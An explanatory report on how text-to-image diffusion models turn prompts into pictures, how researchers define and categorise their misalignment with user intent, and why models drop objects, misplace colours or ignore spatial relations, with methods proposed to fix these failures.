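# Aligning text-to-image models with human intent: what counts as misalignment

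## How does a text-to-image model turn words into a picture?

A text-to-image model is a computer program that produces a picture from a written description. The description, along with any images the user supplies with it, is the prompt. These programs became widely available in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download and run, and their use has grown enormously since. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion pictures a week with the company's tools. Most of these pictures look good, but they may not show what the user wanted. Researchers study this problem under the name of alignment. Many of the failures come from particular parts of the model, so this report first explains how the model works.

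A correct picture for the prompt "a red cube left of a blue ball" needs two objects, the right colour on each, and the right order from left to right. Stable Diffusion v1 is long out of date, but it is simple, and most later designs are variations on it.

### Starting from noise

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means it makes a picture by starting from random static and removing noise a little at a time. Some other image models predict a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text, but diffusion and its close relatives dominate the research on alignment. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that the method could produce high-quality pictures.

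Training begins by running the process in the easy direction, from picture to noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is a training picture, $\epsilon$ is a block of random numbers of the same size, and $t$ is a step number from 1 to 1,000. The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ follows a preset schedule, falling from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ rises. The picture looks untouched at step 1, but by step 1,000 less than one percent of its original strength remains. Adding the noise involves no learning, but a neural network must learn to reverse this process. It takes the noisy picture $x_t$ and the step number and outputs an estimate of the noise $\epsilon$. Training adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between this estimate and the noise actually added.

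The model predicts the noise rather than the clean picture for mostly empirical reasons, since either one can be calculated from the other by simple arithmetic. Ho and colleagues found early on that predicting the clean picture gave worse results. They also found that plain squared error worked better than the more principled objective from which they had derived it, with an FID of 3.17 compared with 13.51. FID measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better. They attribute the improvement to the plain version putting less weight on nearly clean pictures, which are easy, and more on the hard cases.

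To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. In each round, the network estimates the noise in the image, and the program subtracts a fraction of that estimate and adds a little fresh noise. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 rounds. The starting noise contains no hidden picture, so the first estimates are vague. Broad shapes emerge first and details last, so the early rounds largely determine which side the cube is on.

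### The latent image

Doing all this on pixels takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the strongest pixel-based models takes 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor, with much of the computation going into detail that no viewer would notice. In their method, one network, the encoder, first compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, known as the latent image. Diffusion takes place entirely on this grid, and a second network, the decoder, turns the result back into pixels.

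*Multimodal Foundation Models* (Li, Gan and colleagues, 2023) gives the sizes for Stable Diffusion v1. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, holds 786,432 numbers. Its latent image is 64 by 64 with four numbers at each position, or 16,384 numbers, which makes it 48 times smaller. Each position represents a patch of 8 by 8 pixels.

Compression loses some detail. Rombach and colleagues tried shrinking each side of a picture by factors from 1 to 32 and found the best balance between 4 and 16; at 32, too much was lost. They also warned that the decoder could become a bottleneck in tasks that need pixel-level accuracy. A cube and a ball are easy to preserve, but small lettering is harder, so developers of newer models train their encoders and decoders on large numbers of documents, slides and posters.

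### Getting the words in

To connect the picture to the prompt, the model needs a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers. Stable Diffusion v1 uses the text half of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web to give a picture and its caption similar numbers. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), up to a limit of 77, and produces 768 numbers for each. A token's numbers also depend on the words before it, so the numbers for "cube" may already carry some trace of "red".

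The denoising network, a type known as a U-Net, passes the latent image through a series of blocks that first shrink it and then enlarge it again. In each block the picture draws on the text through a step called cross-attention:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$ (the queries) has one row for every position in the latent image. $K$ and $V$ (the keys and values) each have one row for every token of the prompt. The network computes all three using weights it learned in training, and $d$ is the length of a row in $Q$ and $K$. Multiplying $Q$ by the transpose of $K$ gives a score for every pairing of a position with a token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from getting too large, and the softmax converts each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The resulting table of weights is called the attention map. At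 the full resolution of the latent image, it has 4,096 rows, one for each position, and 77 columns, one for each token. Multiplying the map by $V$ gives each position a weighted blend of information from the tokens.

When generation goes well, the positions where the cube is forming put much of their weight on "red" and "cube", and those on the other side put more on "blue" and "ball". The formula does not guarantee this, because it has no rule that ties "red" to "cube" and keeps it off the ball. "Left" is another column in the table, and it can affect the layout only in ways the network has learned from examples. Misdirected attention is one of the main suspected causes when a picture omits an object or swaps two colours.

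### What the loss measures

With the latent image and the text in place, the training objective, or loss, that Rombach and colleagues used is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

The symbol $\epsilon$ is again the added noise, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of it, given the noisy latent image $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the encoded caption $\tau(y)$. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over captioned training pictures, random noise and steps.

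Suppose the training set contains a photograph with the caption "a red cube left of a blue ball". The loss compares 16,384 predicted numbers with 16,384 true ones, and the caption matters only to the extent that it improves the predictions. When the noise is light, the cube is visible in the input and the caption adds very little. When the noise is heavy, the caption helps much more. But no term in the loss corresponds to "there is a cube" or "the cube is on the left". If the network gets the textures right but the order wrong, the error raises the loss only through the numbers that differ as a result. When a user types a new prompt, there is no true picture to compare with, so the program doesn't compute the loss and returns whatever the last denoising step produces.

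Li and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the objective "does not directly enforce" that pictures follow their prompts exactly. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a far stronger model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists faithfulness to the prompt among the things that denoising training does not directly capture.

Training on captioned pictures does teach a model to follow prompts, but only as well as the captions allow. A network with the lowest possible loss would reproduce, for each caption, the whole range of training pictures that belong to it. If the captions were accurate and complete, its pictures would follow prompts just as well. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, reports that models with a lower loss on held-out data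 also did better on tests of prompt following and in human ratings. But a web caption for the cube photograph might only say "my desk", so developers have had other models write new captions. In the usual training mix of MOSS-Image, an open model from October 2026, machine-written captions of three different lengths outnumber the original ones by four to one, according to the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026).

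### Turning up the prompt

A model trained in this way tends to follow the prompt too weakly, and nearly every system has relied on the same correction. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed deleting the caption at random from a share of the training examples, so that a single network learns to denoise both with a prompt and without one. (The share is 10 percent in Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0.) During generation, the program obtains both guesses at every step and combines them:

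$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

The first guess uses the encoded prompt $c$, the second uses none, and $w$ sets the strength. At $w = 0$ this is ordinary generation. Larger values amplify the prompt's effect, because the formula is equivalent to the guess with the prompt plus $w$ times the difference that the prompt made. Some sources, including the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), write the strength as a single number equal to $1+w$, so that 0 means ignoring the prompt and anything above 1 means moving away from the unprompted guess.

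On a standard set of captioned photographs, guidance substantially improved the FID of Rombach and colleagues' text-to-image model, from 23.31 to 12.63. As $w$ rises, the individual pictures get better but more alike. Ho and Salimans motivate the formula by imagining a classifier that infers the prompt from the picture. Guidance pushes the picture towards whatever would make the prompt easier to infer. They add that the real network's two guesses need not correspond to any such classifier.

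Guidance also acts on the prompt as a whole. If "red cube" and "blue ball" shift the guess strongly and "left of" hardly shifts it, guidance multiplies both shifts by the same factor. If the network has learned the relation badly, a higher $w$ should push the image more strongly toward the wrong arrangement.

After the last step, a single pass through the decoder turns the latent image into the 512 by 512 pixel image that the user sees.

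### What has changed by 2026

Current models still start from noise and work on a latent image. Most have changed the route between the two. In flow matching, the noisy version of a picture lies on a straight line between the picture and the noise:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

with $t$ now running from 0 (clean picture) to 1 (pure noise). The network learns to predict the direction of that line, $\epsilon - x_0$, again by squared error, and generation follows the predicted direction back from noise to picture. A straight path tolerates bigger steps than a curved one, so fewer are necessary. The advantage was not automatic. When Esser and colleagues compared 61 ways of setting up the training, the plain straight-line version did worse than an older noise-predicting one, with an average rank of 5.67 against 2.88. It came out on top, at 1.54, only after they made training concentrate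 on the middle of the path, where the direction is hardest to guess. Qwen-Image-2.0 needs 40 steps, and a compressed version of it needs 4. As for prompts, the new loss has the same limitation as the old one: it measures errors in direction, with no separate term for the cube.

The way models combine text and image has changed more. In Stable Diffusion v1, the encoded prompt stays the same from the first step to the last, and information flows only from the words to the picture. Esser and colleagues argued that this is not ideal. They replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which cuts the latent image into small patches and joins them with the text tokens in one sequence. The attention formula is essentially the same, except that the queries, keys and values all come from the combined sequence, as written out in *UniDG* (2026). Patches and words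 attend to each other, so the numbers that represent "left" can change as the picture takes shape. Esser and colleagues reported better text comprehension and lettering, and higher human ratings.

The text encoders have grown too. Stable Diffusion 3 and the Flux models combine CLIP with T5, a larger model trained only on text, while Qwen-Image uses a vision-language model to represent the text, as *DiTailed* (2026) summarises. The two newest designs in the table below use general-purpose models of the kind that power chatbots.

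| | Stable Diffusion v1 (2022) | Qwen-Image-2.0 (May 2026) | MOSS-Image (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | CLIP | Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Prompt limit | 77 tokens | about 1,000 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Text meets picture through | cross-attention in a U-Net | joint attention in a transformer | joint attention in a transformer |

The latent image has also become richer. Based on the figures in the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), a 512 by 512 picture becomes a 32 by 32 grid with 64 numbers at each position. This grid is coarser than the one in Stable Diffusion v1 but holds four times as many numbers overall.

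Users now usually deal with a system built around such a model. Qwen-Image-2.0 accepts pictures and text in the same sequence, so one model both generates and edits pictures. After training the base model on captioned pictures, its developers train it further on human preferences. Both 2026 systems in the table can pass the prompt through a language model before denoising starts. In MOSS-Image, OpenAI's GPT-6 expands a short request into a detailed specification with coordinates for each element. Someone who types "a red cube left of a blue ball" may therefore get a picture generated from a much longer text that they never see.

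It is uncertain how much of this applies to the leading commercial systems, because their makers have not published the designs. In their survey of the field, *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) title their account of those systems "A Speculative Reading".

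## What do researchers mean when they call an image model misaligned?

In their 2023 survey, Li and colleagues define alignment research on text-to-image models as work on models that "can easily follow human intents" and so produce the picture a person wants. The definition does not cover whether the picture is beautiful or harmful. Because it includes the word "easily", a model is still badly aligned if a user has to reword a prompt forty times before it puts the cube to the left of the ball, even though it can make the picture.

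Most papers, they observe, take on one weakness of the base model at a time. They sort these weaknesses into four groups. Yang, in *Alignments in Text-to-Image Generation*, had already used the same four as headings for a conference tutorial, and went on to lead the writing of that chapter of the survey. The groups, with the reason for each, are:

- Layout control, the user's ability to fix where things appear. Text is bad at pinning content to exact regions. "On the left" doesn't settle how far left, or how large.
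- Editing, which means changing an existing picture as instructed while leaving the rest as it was. People often have a picture that is nearly right, from a camera or from a model, and want an adjustment rather than a new picture.
- Prompt adherence, or how far the picture shows what the prompt states. The training loss has no term for it, as noted earlier, so models skip phrases or misplace colours.
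- Concept customisation, which means making a model depict a particular person, animal or object known from a few example pictures. A pet or a relative has too many small details to put into words.

Of the four weaknesses of 2023, poor prompt adherence is the only one in which the model fails to use information it already has. The other three were largely due to missing inputs. Layout and customisation were limited by what words can specify, since no model could draw a particular dog from the words "my dog". Editing was limited because a model that takes only text can't receive the photograph to be edited. Newer models that accept images alongside text have solved much of this problem, although a model can fail to use an image just as it can fail to use a phrase.

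The inputs are also what separates the four groups most cleanly. Li and colleagues distinguish text that describes the picture, text that gives an instruction, and a supplied image. Each task uses its own combination:

| Task | Description | Instruction | Supplied image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text-to-image | the whole picture | none | none |
| Layout control with boxes | the whole picture, with box coordinates written into the text | none | none |
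| Layout control with maps | the whole picture | none | a map of regions, edges, depth or body poses |
| Editing | whatever the instruction refers to | "change the dog's color to blue" | the picture to change |
| Concept customisation | the new scene | make a dog that looks like this one | pictures of the dog |

Editing and customisation take the same kinds of input, and a layout map is an image too, so the instruction has to settle what the supplied image is for. Take a photograph of a dog. A request for a cat in the same layout is layout control, a request to change the dog's colour is editing, and a request for the same dog asleep is customisation. The model has to preserve the arrangement for the cat, everything but the colour for the edit, and only the dog's identity for the sleeping dog. (The survey's authors expected a single model to handle all of these eventually.)

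### One request that needs all four

Suppose someone has a photograph of their living room and wants to see their own dog in it, on a red chair at the left. They give the model the photograph, four snapshots of the dog, a box drawn over the left side of the room, and the text "a dog sitting on a red chair".

The model fails at prompt adherence if the chair comes out brown or the dog is standing next to it. It fails at layout control if the chair is in the middle of the room, outside the box. It fails at editing if the chair is fine but the bookcase behind it has lost a shelf, and at customisation if everything is in place but the dog is a different terrier.

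These four categories overlap, however, and they describe what the user supplied better than what went wrong. If the user had typed "at the left" instead of drawing a box, the same misplaced chair would count as a failure of prompt adherence. Li and colleagues list wrong counts and wrong spatial relations among the failures of prompt following, and report that box inputs help with both. If the dog's coat comes out reddish, the model may have spread "red" from the chair to the dog, which is a familiar prompt-following error, but the owner will notice that this isn't their dog. The demands can also conflict. A dog copied exactly from a snapshot taken in full sun will look pasted into a dim room, so the model has to darken the coat without making it look like a different dog.

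### Aligned with whom?

Other researchers were already using "alignment" more broadly when the survey appeared. Five months earlier, *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had listed four ways in which models depart from human preference: mismatches between text and picture, deformed bodies, departures from "average or mainstream" taste, and toxic or biased content. Only the first is also on the survey's list.

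In *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) define alignment broadly enough that it can mean matching the user's intent as the prompt describes it, favouring qualities that people generally like, or avoiding offensive and unsafe output. Work on personalisation adds the individual user's taste. A picture can therefore meet or miss at least four standards, set by the prompt, the average viewer, the individual user and social norms.

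A match with the prompt is the easiest to check, since anyone can count the cubes, while average preference is harder. Xu and colleagues asked trained annotators to rank several pictures for each of 8,878 prompts, which produced 136,892 pairs of a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked picture. Two annotators who judged the same pair agreed about 65 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent by chance. Such data show an average preference, but many individual annotators don't share it.

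To apply the individual standard, researchers need some record of the person. *Personalized Image Generation with Reasoning and Reflection* (2026) uses two vision-language models, which can process both pictures and text, for its evaluation. The models receive a user's past pictures and captions and a new picture, then rate from 1 to 5 how well its style and content match the history and how plausibly it belongs to that user. This measures habit more than intent, because someone whose history is all muted landscapes may want a neon birthday card today, and a picture that fits the history would be wrong for that request.

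Social norms can require a model to depart from the prompt. Lamba and colleagues, who treat safety as a subset of alignment, write that a safely aligned model should refuse or alter prompts intended to produce disallowed content. By their standard, the model's output should not match such a prompt.

In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) had a vision-language model rewrite 300 ordinary photo captions to ask for qualities that people usually dislike. One rewritten prompt called for a noisy, badly lit picture without background detail. The researchers compared a picture that fitted this prompt with one made from the original caption. They scored both against the rewritten prompt using HPSv3, a reward model, which is trained to give pictures scores that predict human judgment. The picture that fitted the rewritten prompt scored 0.17, while the one made from the original caption scored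 11.56.

So the noisy picture matches the prompt but rates very poorly by average taste. It may well also be what the individual user wanted, if they needed something ugly for a satirical poster. HPSv3 also gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a 5.23, while conventionally attractive AI pictures can reach 10 to 15. We can't tell from one pair and one painting how often the conflict arises, but Guo and colleagues describe the bias as systemic in the models they tested.

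HPSv3's scores represent the mean preference of an "imaginary, abstract person", as its developers intended. The annotators were a narrow sample, with about 89 percent of them between 18 and 40. The developers also trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95 percent. This probably makes the scores more consistent, but it discards the disputed pairs, where unusual tastes would show up.

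For ordinary requests, the image that best matches the prompt is usually also the one the average viewer prefers. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) reports a strong correlation between a measure of text-image match and several scores of human preference. In one of its examples, annotators preferred a picture with two portals, which matched the prompt, to an otherwise high-quality picture with only one.

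This overlap makes it hard to tell which standard a set of human judgments reflects. In *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026), for instance, raters gave three pictures a single ranking based on prompt match, aesthetic quality and composition together. If picture A ranks above picture B, we can't tell from the ranking whether A matched the prompt better or just looked better. A model trained on such rankings will learn some mixture of the two without anyone having chosen the proportions.

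### Sorting by technique, by error and by stage

*Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) groups papers by technique. Some methods use reinforcement learning to raise a reward model's score, others train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected pictures, and others leave the model unchanged and adjust the generation process. This grouping helps readers choose a method, and the survey compares the resources the methods require and their typical failures. It is less useful for working out what is wrong with a picture, because a wrong number of apples and an ugly colour scheme fall under the same heading if the same technique addresses both.

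They also exclude masks and sketches because, in their view, such inputs specify what to generate, whereas alignment concerns how a method enforces preferences. That rule removes most of layout control, which makes up a quarter of the 2023 list. The rule is hard to apply consistently. Their survey includes automatic prompt rewriting, which also changes the specification of what to generate. The rule also affects how large the field appears. In a revision of the survey, they count 6.5 percent of alignment studies as being about diffusion models and 93.5 percent about language models. Including boxes, masks and example pictures would presumably give image models a larger share.

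In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) started from user complaints and sorted the errors into 11 broad and 27 specific kinds. They wrote 25 to 30 prompts to provoke each specific kind, and human annotators marked whether each resulting picture contained the error. Sorting this finely helps show what went wrong, whereas a single pass-or-fail grade for a prompt like "six oval stones" would not show whether the model got the number or the shape wrong. Within the broad category "Attribute", which includes both colours and counts, a model from the Flux family succeeded on 93 percent of the colour prompts and none of the counting prompts. All five models tested are old by now, so these numbers are no guide to current systems.

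Nearly all 27 kinds belong under prompt adherence. The list has no entries for box inputs, damage to a source photograph, or showing the wrong individual dog. Hayes and colleagues mostly avoided questions of taste because they wanted prompts whose results a human grader could judge objectively. Some of the eleven broad categories overlap, since a mismatch between background and foreground appears under four of them.

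Yan and Cheng (2026), in *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, trace how a user's intent passes through the system. Their review covers studies published from January 2020 to September 2026 on tuning or steering diffusion models towards human goals. They define intent as the user's overall goal for both the process and the picture, and treat prompts, clicks and ratings as outward signs of it.

A prompt can leave out much of what a person wants. The owner of the dog in the living room, for example, might want a warm, slightly funny picture for a card to their mother.

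1. The owner expresses the wish. They type a short prompt, and the mother and the joke drop out.
2. The system represents the prompt and the snapshots as something it can compute with, such as required objects and attributes.
3. Developers need a proxy, a stand-in for the owner's judgment that can run automatically. A reward model trained on strangers' ratings may cover attractiveness and accuracy, but hardly what one family finds funny.
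4. If there are several scores, the developers have to combine them, often with fixed weights.
5. They optimise, either by training the model towards higher scores or by steering each picture during generation.
6. Someone validates the result, quite possibly with scores closely related to the ones that guided the optimisation.

Yan and Cheng call the potential mismatch between the intent and the computed objective the Human–Proxy Gap. An inaccurate reward model can widen this gap, but making the model accurate does not close it. Even if a reward model predicted strangers' ratings perfectly and the generator maximised those ratings, the owner could still dislike the card. The gap is hard to observe, but researchers can observe Human–Proxy Disagreement, where an automatic score and human judges rank the same pictures differently. Systematic disagreement is useful evidence of a gap, but a single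 discrepancy is not conclusive because human judges also disagree with one another.

A user's priorities can also change as they work, which fixed weights on those priorities cannot reflect. The user may care most about accuracy at the start, want more variety after seeing a few candidates, and near the end care mainly about keeping what is already right.

Yan and Cheng also list four goals that people have (quality, fidelity, individual preference and control over the process), but their list differs in content from the 2023 one. Fidelity includes following the prompt, preserving a layout and editing only one part of an image, while individual preference includes keeping a person or a pet recognisable.

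The review has no experiments or user studies of its own, and by its own account, the studies it covers do not consistently examine topics such as creative exploration and long-term satisfaction. It identifies where intent can get lost but does not measure how much is lost at each point. It also excludes papers on ordinary control by text, position or structure from its core set unless preferences enter the optimisation. A paper whose only contribution was letting the owner draw a box for the chair would be central to the 2023 survey but fall outside both Yan and Cheng's core set and Liu and colleagues' scope.

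### What the fourfold list leaves out

Li and colleagues describe intentions as input conditions that users give the model, such as text, boxes or masks. This description doesn't easily cover expectations that users never enter. For example, users don't specify that a dog should have four legs, but anyone would consider a five-legged dog a failure. Xu and colleagues put such failures under the heading "deformed bodies", and Hayes and colleagues have a heading for human anatomy.

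More recent work explicitly separates what the user wants from what the prompt says. *AtelierEval* (2026), a test of how well people and language models write prompts, uses one symbol for the intent and another for the prompt, so its notation can represent a model that faithfully follows a bad prompt and produces the wrong image. In the user study of *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), participants answered separate questions about whether the system helped them get the best possible image, provide the right input, and clarify what they wanted. The 2023 list doesn't cover users who are still working out what they want.

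Matching people's taste only partly counts as alignment. In the tutorial slides, Yang lists early papers on tuning models to human preferences, including *ImageReward*, under "better following prompts". That grouping works as long as people prefer the more accurate picture. But Guo and colleagues found that generators tuned for general aesthetic appeal often produced conventionally beautiful pictures when the prompt called for the opposite, so a model can become more popular even if it doesn't follow prompts any better.

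Diversity is missing for another reason, which is that only a set of pictures can have it. Twenty pictures may each show the right dog on the right chair, but if the pose and lighting never change, the set may still disappoint an owner who wanted ideas. Yan and Cheng warn that optimising strongly towards a score can narrow the range in this way. A benchmark that grades pictures one at a time would not detect this loss.

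The 2023 survey does include avoiding harm, along with aesthetics, among the aims that future tuning should balance against prompt adherence. But harm has no natural place in a definition of alignment as following intent. If a user asks for a flyer covered in hate symbols and the model supplies one, the model has followed the user's intent exactly. By the standard of Lamba and colleagues, it should have refused the request or altered it.

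## Why do models leave out or mix up what a prompt says?

Most failures of prompt adherence are of five kinds:

- Missing objects. Given "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", Stable Diffusion v1 may draw the bowl and no cat. Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, call this "catastrophic neglect".
- Attributes on the wrong object. Feng, He and colleagues (2022), in *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*, got a white bench and a brown building from "a brown bench in front of a white building".
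- Wrong counts. The prompt asks for three apples and the picture has two.
- Wrong spatial relations. The red cube ends up to the right of the blue ball.
- Ignored negation. The prompt says "a street with no cars" and the street has cars.

In 2022, models usually left out or mixed up part of the prompt. Feng and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion v1.4 on 500 prompts of the form "a red apple and a yellow banana". Both objects appeared in 34.5 percent of the pictures, and both had the right colours in only 19.2 percent. Newer models handle two objects much better but still often leave something out when a prompt names more. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, tested FLUX.1-Dev, an open model from 2024. It drew everything in 81 percent of pictures when the prompt named two objects, 44 percent when it named four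 and 18 percent when it named six. If each object had an independent 90 percent chance of appearing, which would match the result for two, the figure for six would be 53 percent, so the objects seem to interfere with each other.

Researchers have blamed the training captions, the text encoder, the way words share attention, and the training loss, and several of these could contribute at once. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that change only one of them.

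### Captions that skip the obvious

In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the 2023 paper behind OpenAI's DALL-E 3, Betker, Goh and colleagues blamed the captions used in training. People who caption pictures for the web tend to name the main subject and leave out obvious details, such as the sink in a kitchen or the number, positions and colours of objects. Some captions don't describe the picture at all, such as an advertisement for a plumbing shop that accompanied a photograph of a bathtub. A model trained on such pairs gets little practice at connecting "three" or "left of" with anything visible. Captions presumably mention absent things even less often, which would give a model few chances to learn what "no cars" looks like.

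To fix this, they trained a captioning model and rewrote the captions of the whole dataset. They fine-tuned one version to describe only the main subject and another to describe everything, including the background, the colours and any visible text. Then they trained three identical image models on the same pictures: one with only the original captions, one with 95 percent short synthetic captions, and one with 95 percent long synthetic captions. Both models trained on synthetic captions scored slightly better than the baseline when tested on original captions and markedly better when tested on long descriptions.

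This comparison scored pictures by CLIP similarity, which is poor at detecting the failures listed above. Chefer and colleagues point out that a picture of a cat alone can score well for "a cat and a dog". The experiment therefore shows that the pictures contained more of what the captions mentioned, but it provides little evidence about whether the colours were on the right objects. DALL-E 3 itself did far better than DALL-E 2 on tests of colour and shape, but Betker and colleagues warn that it also had many other improvements and that they did not measure the effect of each separately.

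Later work supports long captions with better-controlled comparisons. *Lens* (2026) compared three small models of identical design, and the one trained only on dense captions made the best pictures. The order of details in a caption may matter too. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) recaptioned 19 million pictures so that every caption followed the same order, then fine-tuned models on either the ordered captions or shuffled versions of them. The ordered captions gave better prompt adherence in what the paper calls preliminary experiments.

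Training on long captions also creates a problem, because users type short prompts. *i1* (2026) reports that models trained mostly on short captions do better on short test prompts, while those trained mostly on long captions do better when the same prompt is repeated several times. Repetition adds no information, so part of the difficulty must be the prompt's length. This is one reason current systems use a language model to expand a prompt before generating an image.

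### What the text encoder does to the words

In "a yellow apple and red bananas", the vector (list of numbers) that CLIP produces for "bananas" includes some information from the earlier word "yellow", and bananas are usually yellow anyway. Feng and colleagues showed this mixing by generating a picture from "a red apple", then replacing the vectors with those of the same words taken from "a green bag and a red apple". With the same starting noise, the apple now had a solid green patch. This was a single case study, but only the vectors differed between the two runs.

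In *TIE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran larger tests of the same kind and found that the object and colour named second in a prompt went wrong far more often than those named first. Words late in a prompt get vectors whose weight is spread more evenly over their components, which usually means they point closer to the average of all CLIP vectors. To test whether this matters, they rotated the vectors of objects and colours. Rotating them towards the average raised the rate of lost concepts from 27.3 to 35.7 percent, and rotating them away lowered it to 22.3 percent. Equally large rotations in random directions barely changed the rate.

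Hiding the colour word from the other tokens in only the first layer of the encoder raised the loss rate by 58.5 percentage points, compared with 1 point when it was hidden in only a middle layer. So CLIP forms much of the connection between a colour and its object in the first layer, and later layers don't restore it if it is lost there.

If contaminated vectors are the cause, cleaner ones should help. That was the idea of StructureDiffusion, the method that Feng and colleagues proposed in 2022. For "a red cube left of a blue ball" it works as follows:

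1. A parser extracts the noun phrases, "a red cube" and "a blue ball".
2. CLIP encodes the full prompt, and then each phrase separately.
3. The program makes a copy of the full sequence for each phrase and inserts that phrase's separate encoding in its place. In one copy, "ball" now has a vector that has never been near "red".
4. The network computes the attention map $M$ once, from the full prompt.
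5. It computes values from all the sequences, applies the same map to each, and averages the results:

$$O = \frac{1}{k+1}\left(MV_p + MV_1 + \dots + MV_k\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of phrases, $V_p$ holds the values from the full prompt, and $V_1$ to $V_k$ hold those from the copies. With two phrases the average has three terms, and in two of them "ball" still has its old vector. The averaging therefore dilutes the contamination by a third without removing it. And because the map stays the same, an object that had no place in the picture still has none. (Feng and colleagues offer a variant with several maps for that case.)

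The gains were small. The share of pictures with both objects rose from 34.5 to 38.0 percent, and the share with both objects in the right colours rose from 19.2 to 22.7 percent. Among pictures that had both objects, the share with correct colours rose from 56 to 60 percent. The contamination is real, but treating it this way did not fix most of the failures.

Developers then added T5, which preserves more of a sentence's structure. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) studied what an image model does with T5's output in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*. They trained small models from scratch on pictures of two coloured shapes, each with a correct caption such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". Some models used T5, and others used a fixed random vector for each word plus a code for its position.

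Both kinds learned the task, but in different ways. The random-vector model used two attention heads (parallel units that each compute their own attention map). One head used the relation word to mark the region where the first object should go, and the other then matched that region with the word for the shape. When the researchers blocked the first head's access to the relation word, accuracy on relations fell from 67 to 33 percent.

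In the T5 model, hiding the relation word made almost no difference because T5 had already mixed the relation into the vectors of the other words. The image model got it mainly from the second shape word. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by subtracting the "lower left" component from that word's vector and adding a "lower right" one, which moved the objects accordingly.

Packing everything into one vector made the T5 model fragile. Adding "the" before the second object cut its accuracy on relations from 81 to 50 percent, while the random-vector model was unaffected. Ordinary captions often contain "the", so a model trained on millions of them may not share this weakness. Wang and colleagues also examined PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained model, and found spatial information in both the relation word and the object words. But this was a weak test because PixArt-Sigma was so bad at relations, with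 more than trivial accuracy on only 8 of 30 object pairs.

The control model without position codes had no information about word order, so "red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square" were identical inputs. It still drew the right shapes in 86 percent of pictures, but got the relation between them right in only 21 percent.

### Words that get no part of the picture

A model can encode a prompt well and still leave part of it out of the image. Cross-attention makes every position in the latent image attend to something, but it doesn't ensure that every word receives attention. If every position attends to "bowl", the model leaves out the cat.

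Attend-and-Excite, the method that Chefer and colleagues introduced, adds the missing rule during generation. It leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the latent image. At each of the first 25 of 50 denoising steps:

1. The network runs once, and the program averages its attention maps at a resolution of 16 by 16.
2. The program discards the weight on the marker that opens every prompt, which absorbs a great deal of attention, and rescales the rest.
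3. It smooths the map of each subject word $s$ to get $A_s$. Without smoothing, one strong position could satisfy the rule while the picture showed only a scrap of the animal.
4. It computes a loss from the highest value in each map:

$$L = \max_s L_s, \qquad L_s = 1 - \max(A_s)$$

5. It changes the latent image $z$ slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, $z' = z - \alpha\nabla_z L$, and carries on denoising from there.

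If the peak is 0.8 for "cube" and 0.2 for "ball", their losses are 0.2 and 0.8, so $L = 0.8$. Because $L$ takes only the larger loss, the cube has no influence on the update, and the latent image changes so that some region draws more on "ball". If this raised the ball's peak to 0.6 but lowered the cube's to 0.4, $L$ would be 0.6 and the next update would favour the cube.

One update per step may be too weak, so at three points the program repeats the update until every subject's peak reaches a minimum value. The minimum is 0.05 at the start, 0.5 at step 10 and 0.8 at step 20. Chefer and colleagues raise the minimum gradually because too many updates at once produce incoherent pictures.

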